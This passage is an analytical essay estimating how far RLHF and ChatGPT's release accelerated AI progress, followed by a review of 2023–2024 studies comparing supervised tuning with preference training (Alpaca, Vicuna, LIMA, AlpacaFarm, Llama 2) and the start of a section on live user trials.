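Christiano thought that $10 billion was far too much to attribute to one product, so Habryka explained where the figure came from. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that about 50% of this could vary from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on whether products succeeded. By these estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. Habryka thought this was a reasonable share for the biggest AI product in years.

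Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. Spending $50 billion a year would let each big technology company employ about 55,000 people on AI, at $900,000 each for salary and equipment, when its entire workforce was 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the total for all the major companies together was nearer $50 billion. A smaller total would lower the dollar amount attributed to ChatGPT but not its share, which Habryka's method puts at 2% to 5% of total investment. If the total were $100 billion, ChatGPT would account for $2 billion to $5 billion.

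Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more than 100% of the variation in AI investment once it had covered Google's leadership, the existence of OpenAI, GPT-3 and everything else. He later found a flaw in this objection. When many independent factors affect a total, it is the squares of their effects that add up:

$$\sigma^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2$$

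Here $\sigma$ is the typical variation in total investment and $e_i$ is the typical effect of factor $i$. If $\sigma$ is $100 billion, 100 factors could each move investment by $10 billion, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. ChatGPT would then account for only 1% of the variance. Habryka agreed that he too had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly, but the correction makes his $10 billion figure easier to believe.

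The next step was to turn money into time. Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted a single year. He didn't set out a formula, but a simple one gives similar results:

$$\Delta t \approx T\,\alpha\,\frac{\Delta I}{I}$$

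$T$ is how long the extra investment lasts, $\Delta I/I$ is the proportional increase in investment, and $\alpha$ is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% increase. If $\alpha$ is one third, an increase of 2% to 5% saves between two and six days if it lasts one year, and between one and two and a half weeks if it lasts three.

Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI simply hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI, and counted it as three to five times as effective as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, and from the likelihood that new investment attracts more.

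Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his estimate, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the multiplier. In February 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by a further 50% after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, though that count may have been much too high.

### RLHF's share of the effect

The estimates so far are for ChatGPT, and RLHF is responsible for only part of them. If $R$ is the number of days by which the release brought AGI forward, and $s$ is the share of this that depended on RLHF, then RLHF's part is

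$$A = R \times s$$

The table gives $A$ in days for the ends of both men's ranges. The results are illustrative, because every input is a guess.

| How far the release brought AGI forward | RLHF's share 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano, low) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 weeks (Christiano, high) | 2.8 | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| 8 weeks (Habryka, low) | 5.6 | 14 | 28 | 45 |
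| 16 weeks (Habryka, high) | 11 | 28 | 56 | 90 |

Habryka's share of at least 50% gives a speedup of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano didn't name a share, but if "very similar" means that 10% of the effect depended on RLHF, his speedup is one to three days. Habryka's result is therefore 20 to 40 times Christiano's. Their disagreement about ChatGPT accounts for a factor of four to eight, and their disagreement about RLHF for a factor of five.

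Across the whole table, the release effect matters more because it varies sixteenfold, while the share varies eightfold. But if OpenAI could have trained an equally successful chatbot on good dialogues by November 2022, the share is zero and so is every figure in the table. Evidence about training methods can also narrow the range for the share, but comparing SFT with RLHF can't show how many weeks sooner AGI will arrive because of ChatGPT.

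The word "share" is slightly misleading, because one cause's share doesn't limit another's. A commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have given up without the other. Each is responsible for the entire company, so their shares add up to 200%. ChatGPT may have needed RLHF, a chat window and a free launch in the same way. It makes more sense to read $s$ as the fraction of ChatGPT's effect that would have disappeared without RLHF. If there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would have had to withdraw the chatbot for good, and it would otherwise have done just as well, $s$ is 30%. If OpenAI could have repaired and relaunched it within a few months, $s$ is lower.

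### Whether someone else would have built RLHF

Christiano thought companies were going to use RLHF sooner or later. If they never did, he expected the reason to be that other methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it. His side can therefore argue that if RLHF was valuable, others had a reason to build it, and if it wasn't, AI would have advanced about as fast without it.

The argument leaves out the time others would have needed to develop RLHF, which took OpenAI years. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype for language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. InstructGPT followed in January 2022, three to four years after the team started. A company that started when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and took just as long would have finished around the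 beginning of 2024. With a much better base model, it might have needed half the time and finished before ChatGPT came out.

By the end of 2022, OpenAI was not the only lab using RLHF. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, lists DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude alongside ChatGPT as prominent uses of it. Habryka overlooked DeepMind when he said that no capabilities-focused lab apart from Anthropic had set up its own RLHF. He dismissed Anthropic as evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI, and he asked for examples with no connection to Christiano or his opinions.

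Neither laboratory meets that standard. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017 and persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of simulated feedback in the first project. Irving left for DeepMind after starting OpenAI's language-model team. Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Google's LaMDA did not use RLHF, though both companies had far more money than OpenAI. In 2022, RLHF was mostly used where people from OpenAI's early work had gone, as one would expect if Habryka was right that RLHF depended on those people.

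There are some signs of independent interest in RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on a site for MIT Media Lab alumni, said of OpenAI's paper that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because the smallest InstructGPT model had done so well against GPT-3. The post also mentions that the writer's former labmates had worked with a similar RLHF setup. Google, which used people's judgments to filter LaMDA's replies, was already close to having a reward model. At least some of these people would very likely have seen the value of RLHF before long once chatbots were worth billions.

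Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about ChatGPT's own team. Christiano said that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

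Habryka complained more generally that, as he remembered it, people had defended RLHF research on the grounds that it probably wouldn't happen without them, while also saying that it wasn't speeding up commercial AI. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had reasoned that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, more people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success makes that reasoning look weak, since companies can overlook a valuable method for years.

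A different commenter argued that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have built RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. His team had built RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start on the problems that come after it. This is a fair reply, but if the head start was long enough to help safety research, companies could use it too. Christiano himself conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so he could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something else.

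RLHF may also have sped up AI in a way not counted in Habryka's $10 billion figure. Amodei has said that he and his colleagues at OpenAI scaled up language models because the smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF to work on. If so, RLHF was partly responsible for GPT-3, years before any customer used a model trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the best case against safety researchers was that they had helped train language models at all. But Radford had introduced the training method behind the GPT models for reasons unrelated to safety, and its results gave OpenAI plenty of other reasons to build bigger models.

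### Whether delay stores up progress

Christiano had another reply that doesn't depend on who would have built RLHF. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they found out. He expected this catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. A company that has never spent more than $1 billion on training a model can multiply its budget by ten far more easily than one that already spends $10 billion. He therefore preferred the first transformative AI to come from an expensive training run, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. He also thought the great majority of useful safety research would happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, so extra time with weak systems would be worth less.

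How much this changes the estimates depends on how long people would have stayed unaware. Suppose that ChatGPT started the boom $d$ weeks early, that AI progresses by a fraction $v$ faster during the boom, and that a late start would have made up a fraction $c$ of the lost ground. Then

$$\Delta t = v\,d\,(1-c)$$

Christiano thought people would have noticed AI's progress by GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If $v$ is 20%, ChatGPT brought AGI forward by three weeks before any catching up, and by just over one week if $c$ is 60%. If the public would have taken a full year to notice without ChatGPT, the figures are ten weeks and four weeks. With no catching up, these results fall within Christiano's and Habryka's ranges, so the two could agree about everything except how long the public would have taken to notice. Christiano thought this was a persistent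 difference between them, since he put more weight on fundamentals and Habryka saw events as more random.

GPT-4's launch would also have been less impressive without RLHF, so $d$ may be longer than 15 weeks in a world with no RLHF at all. Sydney, which probably had little effective RLHF, got plenty of attention, but much of it was negative.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that stored-up progress does no harm if people then decide together not to rush. They also doubted that a world with more advanced AI would be a better place to do safety research, because AI that helps careful researchers will also help reckless ones. Christiano predicts that companies will rush, which seems realistic, but they may not catch up as quickly as he assumed. Building chip factories and training researchers takes years, and a later boom would delay both, so $c$ could be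 well below one half.

Habryka was also worried about the number of companies working on AI. He expected regulation to be harder with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI, and he thought they would be less careful than the existing labs. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more, and that sudden advances might make the public keener on regulation. An estimate of the speedup in weeks leaves out these effects, which could matter more to the outcome than a month either way.

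### Later estimates and later investment

In a footnote added long after publishing the post, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten.

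The "few days" estimate covers one person's contribution, including language-model work unrelated to RLHF, rather than RLHF as a whole. Other people at OpenAI would have carried on without him, so the effect of removing RLHF altogether could be several times larger. In the same footnote, Christiano wrote that people still overestimated how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour compared with the methods developers would have used instead.

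Concern about acceleration has continued, but more as a general criticism than as a calculation about ChatGPT. Nielsen (2025), a physicist, argued in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. His concern is with alignment research as a whole, so it applies to RLHF even if RLHF itself sped up AI by only days.

AI investment has kept growing since 2023, which makes $10 billion look small. That alone doesn't change the number of weeks. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved and how far forward it moved them. If yearly investment is $I$ and grows at a rate $g$, moving the whole curve forward by $m$ months adds

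$$\Delta I = I\left[(1+g)^{m/12} - 1\right]$$

to a year's investment. With $300 billion a year and growth of 50%, both chosen for illustration, a shift of one month is worth about $10 billion. Once investment reaches $1 trillion a year, the same one-month shift is worth $34 billion. Habryka's dollar figure would have to rise with the size of the industry, while the time saved stayed the same.

The answer changes if ChatGPT made investment grow faster. Suppose it raised the growth rate from 40% a year to 50% for three years. Investment would then be 23% higher than without ChatGPT, or about seven months ahead. If half of that lead carried over into progress, AGI would arrive about 15 weeks earlier, which is near the top of Habryka's range and far above Christiano's. The boom since 2023 fits this scenario, but it also fits Christiano's view that investors would have spent more as the models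 improved, whether or not they had seen ChatGPT in November 2022.

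## 2023 and 2024: supervised tuning put to the test in open models

Christiano and Habryka's disagreement about RLHF depended on whether supervised training on good dialogues could have replaced it. When they argued in January 2023, few people outside the big laboratories had a base model good enough to test this. By March, Meta had given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and university groups began tuning them with and without RLHF. Comparisons of training methods on the same base model are still informative, although newer models have since overtaken everything these groups built.

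### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) turned the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant for less than $600. They started from 175 instructions and answers written by people and used davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more, which cost under $500. Fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and davinci-003's 89 times.

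Vicuna came out two weeks later. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. Training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claims in its title that the model has 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To compare the two, GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna scored 638 in total, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

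LMSYS called the test non-scientific, and the percentage doesn't mean much. The untuned LLaMA model scored 513, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total, although base models like it often fail to follow instructions at all. GPT-4 marked the answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total varied with the pairing, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as highly as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which is a more informative result.

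Neither model shows what developers could have done without RLHF, because davinci-003 and ChatGPT had both been through it. When a student model $\pi_\phi$ trains on answers sampled from a teacher $\pi_T$, its average loss on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right] = H(\pi_T) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T\,\big\|\,\pi_\phi\big)$$

$H(\pi_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. Training can only reduce the second term, which reaches zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. If the teacher refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will too. With enough examples and a capable enough student, SFT therefore reproduces the results of the teacher's RLHF without a reward model or new preference data. The $600 spent on Alpaca doesn't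 include what OpenAI had already spent on davinci-003.

This does show that supervised training can in principle give a model any behaviour that RLHF can, provided someone supplies the right examples. It is still unclear whether people could have written those examples themselves.

### What the copies learned

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined how closely models trained to imitate ChatGPT matched it. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mainly conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

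Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training after the base model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

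The general copies showed less knowledge than the untuned models, whether or not they had actually lost any. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data was a poor match for the test. They also mention Schulman's argument that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to guess. Examples written by people carry the same risk, because the writer doesn't know which facts the model has learned.

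The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did so 83% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

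Crowd workers without expert knowledge missed many such errors, which undermines the high ratings of Alpaca and Vicuna. We should also be more careful about win rates that favour RLHF, because they come from the same kind of rater. If RLHF mainly makes answers sound more confident and better organised, raters will prefer them whether or not they are more accurate.

The results were encouraging for a company with a strong base model. Gudibande and colleagues found that more imitation data did little to improve the copies, while a larger base model improved their ratings and accuracy. They concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another's persona. The copies even picked up ChatGPT's caution, producing less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way it did. OpenAI already had a strong base model in 2022, GPT-3.5, which imitation couldn't have supplied,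 but it would still have needed a persona to imitate.

### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to showing what people could have done without an RLHF model to copy. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an academic dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves in the voice of a helpful assistant.

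Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial models. In the table, ties count in LIMA's favour.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA beat davinci-003 more often than it lost to it, even though davinci-003 had been through RLHF. A better base model could partly explain this, but LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca built on the same 65-billion-parameter base model and trained on 52 times as many examples, all distilled from davinci-003. A small set of carefully chosen human answers was therefore better training data than a large set of answers from an RLHF model. This is the strongest result in favour of instruction tuning alone, because it removes the need for an RLHF model to supply the training answers.

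The quality of the examples was probably decisive. LIMA's training answers averaged almost 700 tokens, judging by the average lengths Zhou and colleagues give. The answers OpenAI's contractors wrote for the SFT model that lost to InstructGPT averaged 38. In separate experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. OpenAI could have afforded 1,000 long answers in 2021, but it apparently didn't know they would be more useful than 13,000 mostly short ones.

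LIMA still relied on some human judgments of quality. The Stack Exchange answers were the top-voted replies to popular questions, with scores of at least 10. People had therefore rated 40% of the training examples, though they were rating one another's answers, not a model's. Like OpenAI, Zhou and colleagues found that the usual measure of fit was a poor guide to quality, so they chose the final version by looking at its answers to 50 prompts. The test may also have been somewhat easy, because colleagues of the people who wrote the training prompts wrote most of the test prompts, and the two groups had been in contact.

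### Where LIMA failed

Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half of them excellent. Only six failed to do what the prompt asked. The model did worse on the things a public chatbot has to get right.

One weakness was safety. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it failed when the malice was only implied. When someone asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

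LIMA also struggled with conversation. Its 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six out of ten test conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. OpenAI had also used about 30 examples to teach ChatGPT which tasks it couldn't perform, so a handful of demonstrations can sometimes correct a serious fault once developers have noticed it.

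Zhou and colleagues admitted that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. They also found writing good examples laborious and hard to scale up. A company could have worked through the faults by adding demonstrations for each, but that would be closer to Schulman's rounds of editing, in which people repeatedly check what the model gets wrong, than to training once on 1,000 examples.

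### Whether tuning teaches only style

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning only teaches it which style or format to use with users. If they are right, RLHF can do little that a small set of good examples couldn't.

Some later experiments supported them. Lin and colleagues' URIAL method left the base model unchanged and used only a fixed prompt with a few example exchanges, much as Anthropic had done in 2021. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers alone, without the instructions they belonged to. Its answers won about 43% of comparisons with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Pretraining must already have taught the base model a good deal about which answer goes with which instruction,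 and it mainly needed to learn what an answer looks like. Zhao and colleagues (2024), however, replied to the URIAL work that this kind of prompting still fell short of instruction tuning on standard tests.

The hypothesis fits the evidence less well on tasks that require reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a copy of a base model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school maths problems. The specialised models answered far more questions correctly on the tasks they were tuned for. Yet when GPT-4o judged the maths answers, it preferred those of the LIMA-style model, even though many were wrong.

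In 2022, customers who wanted an advertisement or a polite email mostly needed a suitable style, and LIMA suggests that SFT could have supplied it. Customers who wanted help with maths needed correct answers and would eventually have noticed the mistakes. But RLHF didn't help much with that either, since InstructGPT did no better than the SFT model on most tests with a correct answer.

### RLHF and its alternatives on one base model

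The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models compared with LIMA were all built on base models other than LIMA's, so the study can't show how much RLHF would have added to LIMA. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of question more directly in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, collected 10,000 human comparisons of the resulting model's answers, and used them to train it further in several ways. Crowd workers then compared each version's answers to 805 instructions with those of davinci-003.

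| Version | Win rate against davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples (Alpaca) | 40.7% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answer from each pair | 37.9% |
| More SFT, on answers with the best reward scores | 45.7% |
| No more training, best of 1,024 answers by reward score | 50.7% |
| RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

The uncertainty on each of the tuned models is just under two percentage points. SFT provided most of the improvement over the base model, adding about 420 Elo points, and RLHF added another 75. A 75-point gap means the RLHF model would beat the SFT model about 61% of the time, compared with 73.4% in OpenAI's study.

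The comparison put SFT at a disadvantage because Alpaca's training answers came from davinci-003, which was also the opponent. A perfect copy of davinci-003 would win half the time, so an SFT model trained this way had little room to improve on 44.3%. This could also be why another 42,000 examples didn't help. The RLHF model also started by copying davinci-003, but it then learned from people's preferences, so it could overtake davinci-003. Testing whether SFT can do the same would require demonstrations better than davinci-003's answers, and LIMA indicates that people could write them.

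Training on the preferred answer from each pair, a form of rated-sample tuning, made the model worse. That looks bad for the method behind davinci-002, but choosing the better of two answers is a weak filter. If a fraction $g$ of the model's answers are good, and a rater who sees one good and one poor answer picks the good one with probability $a$, the fraction of good answers in the new training data is

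$$g' = g^2 + 2g(1-g)\,a$$

With $g$ at 10%, this gives 19% if the rater is perfect but only 13% if the rater is right two times in three. OpenAI trained on answers that labelers had scored 7 out of 7, a much stricter filter that may have improved its models a lot more.

A reward model was useful even without reinforcement learning. When Dubois and colleagues generated 1,024 answers from the SFT model and showed raters the one with the highest reward score, the model's win rate rose from 44.3% to 50.7%. A company could have sold this in 2022, though generating that many answers to every request would have been prohibitively expensive. With only 16 answers, the win rate was still about 51%, and some customers might have paid for that.

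### How much of the gain was length

Longer answers could account for much of RLHF's advantage. In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the RLHF model's averaged 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Dubois and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer longer answers. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the RLHF model wrote a short explanation of each.

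A simple model shows how strong the raters' bias would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose that doubling an answer's length is worth $\lambda$ Elo points, whatever its quality. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{quality}} + \lambda\,\log_2\frac{637}{278}$$

The logarithm is about 1.2 and the observed gap is 75 points, so $\Delta_{\text{quality}}$ is zero if $\lambda$ is 63. At that value, raters choosing between two equally good answers, one twice as long as the other, would pick the longer one 59% of the time, which is quite plausible.

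ChatGPT's results give some idea of how much answer length can affect AI judges' preferences. When Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, AI judges preferred it to davinci-003 61% of the time. Without the limit, and with slightly different AI judges, it won 89% of the time. The longer answers may have been better, since the limit may have forced ChatGPT to leave out useful material. Still, the 28-point difference is several times larger than RLHF's gain over SFT in the same study.

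If people like longer answers, a company can reasonably supply them, but it doesn't need reinforcement learning to do so, which weakens the case for RLHF. A developer can write longer demonstrations for SFT, as Zhou and colleagues did, and a customer can ask for more detail. Length may also have helped davinci-003 against davinci-002. Human raters judged both the RLHF models and the distilled ones too favorably, for similar reasons.

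### Avoiding harmful answers

RLHF had a much clearer advantage on requests that invite a harmful answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained with SFT and then RLHF, in English and Chinese. The English reward model was trained on 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published. Human judges compared the English models on prompts held out from training.

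| Type of prompt | RLHF preferred | SFT preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |

Excluding ties, the RLHF model won 59% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 93% on harmlessness, and GPT-4's judgments were similar. The helpfulness figure is close to the one implied by AlpacaFarm. When GPT-4 compared each model with ChatGPT on harmlessness, the SFT model lost 45% of the time and the RLHF model lost 24%.

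This fits the suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's post that RLHF mainly helps models avoid bad answers. It also fits LIMA's results, since refusing was one of the things it did worst. The researchers found that their SFT model had a basic ability to recognise harmful prompts but often still complied with them. A company choosing between these two models for a public chatbot would have had a strong reason to pick the RLHF model, even if it considered them about equally helpful.

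Some of this advantage may come from the data, because the RLHF stage added tens of thousands of comparisons about harmlessness, and the researchers didn't train an SFT model on a similar number of well-written refusals. LIMA answered safely 80% of the time after training on 13 such examples, and Gudibande and colleagues' copies learned ChatGPT's caution through SFT alone. Several thousand refusals, including some in response to disguised requests, might have closed much of the gap. But comparisons are easier to collect, because a person can label a harmful answer as worse in seconds without writing a tactful refusal.

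RLHF was also still hard to get right in mid-2023. In the researchers' first attempts with PPO, the reward score kept rising while the answers got longer, but people and GPT-4 judged them no better. The reward model sometimes gave made-up answers higher scores. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, it scored an answer that confidently described the wrong food above one that asked for more information. The researchers needed several modifications to keep training stable, especially a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. When they skipped SFT and applied RLHF directly to the base model, the model lost much of its command of language.

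### Why Meta paid for preferences

Meta had more money than the university groups and a commercial reason to choose the better method. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company built a chat model with up to 70 billion parameters to compete with ChatGPT. Meta began with public instruction datasets, but got notably better results when it replaced millions of these examples with a few thousand that it had commissioned, and it stopped collecting new ones once it had 27,540.

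Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after staff compared 180 human answers with its SFT model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. More demonstrations of the same quality would have improved the model little, so Meta moved its budget to preference comparisons and eventually collected about 1.4 million of them.

Judging answers lets a model improve beyond the people who wrote its examples. If the reward scores of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 10 answers will average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will average 2.5. Training on the best answers raises the mean, and the developer can then repeat the process with the improved model. Developers can similarly choose the best of many human answers, as Zhou and colleagues did using votes on Stack Exchange, but only for questions that many people have already answered.

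For most of the project, until the fourth version of the RLHF model, Meta's only training after the first SFT stage was this kind of rejection sampling, which trained the model on its own best answers. Meta then added PPO. Llama 2 was already ahead of ChatGPT after the third version when scored by Meta's own reward models, though these may have favoured Meta's chatbot. In the final human evaluation, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost about a third. The evaluation left out coding and reasoning.

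In AlpacaFarm, the equivalent of rejection sampling had raised the win rate only from 44.3% to 45.7%. But Dubois and colleagues had 10,000 comparisons and a small model. Meta had about 140 times as many comparisons, and it continued to collect new ones on the latest version's answers to keep the reward model accurate.

*Llama 2* is therefore good evidence that a developer could get most of the way to matching ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. It gives little support for skipping preference data, which was by far the largest part of Meta's effort. PPO was a small addition, taking between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model (200 to 400 steps at 330 seconds each).

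### Stronger judges and stronger teachers

Preference data became much cheaper in 2023 because developers could generate it with a language model. Dubois and colleagues paid about $6 for 1,000 AI-judged comparisons, roughly a fiftieth of what people would have charged. Small groups could then afford preference training, but this brought back the problem of distillation. If a developer trains a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then uses GPT-4 to judge its output, any improvement could come from the preference training or from GPT-4 being a better source of information than GPT-3.5.

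Sharma and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a stronger teacher from that of preference training by using GPT-4 to write the SFT answers as well as to give the feedback. Most of the gain from AI feedback disappeared. Many published improvements from preference training had thus depended on using a judge stronger than the teacher, and developers could have got much of the benefit by buying better example answers. However, GPT-4 was itself trained with RLHF, so its answers would not have been for sale without RLHF. The result shows that preference training often added little once good demonstrations were available, but OpenAI had no stronger model to get them from in 2022.

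### From research models to products

Alpaca and Vicuna were not for sale. LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to build competitors. These obstacles wouldn't have stopped a company with its own base model and writers. But Taori and colleagues also restricted Alpaca to research because they hadn't designed adequate safety measures. They later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and the shortcomings of their content filters. LMSYS also relied on a filter in its demo and said it hadn't done enough to make Vicuna safe.

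Meta's choices are the best guide to what a company would have done with this evidence. Most of LIMA's researchers worked there, and they published their results two months before Llama 2 came out. *Llama 2* cites LIMA approvingly on the value of a small, clean set of examples, and Meta applied that lesson to its SFT stage. It still paid for 1.4 million comparisons. At the rate of about 30 cents per comparison that Dubois and colleagues had paid, these would have cost around $425,000, and probably a good deal more because Meta's conversations were longer. For a company that could afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model, a modest improvement in helpfulness was worth that price, and a large reduction in harmful answers certainly was.

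## 2023 to 2026: trials that measured preference training on real users

Starting in 2023, several companies published results from their own users. These results come closer than win rates from paid judges to measuring what preference training is worth, because win rates can't show whether customers will come back, click or pay.

### How a live trial works

In a randomised trial, or A/B test, a company assigns users at random to one of two versions of a product, then compares what they do. Both groups live through the same events and have similar tastes on average, so any difference between them comes from the product or from chance. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of a new model with everything else that changed that month, such as a price cut or a rival's launch.

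The company can estimate how much luck matters. If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members return after a month, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 10,000 users in each group and return rates of 12% and 13%, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points. The one-point difference is about twice that, roughly the smallest gap researchers usually take seriously. A trial of this size can therefore detect a relative gain of about 8%, but would probably miss one of 2%.

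Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but if the new version of the model also has fresher data or a faster server, the trial measures the combined effect. None of the trials described here quite matches the ideal test of the claim about instruction tuning, which would give one group a model trained with preference data and the other the best supervised model that could be built on the same budget.

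### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of adding a reward model. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, so the trial used preference data without reinforcement learning.

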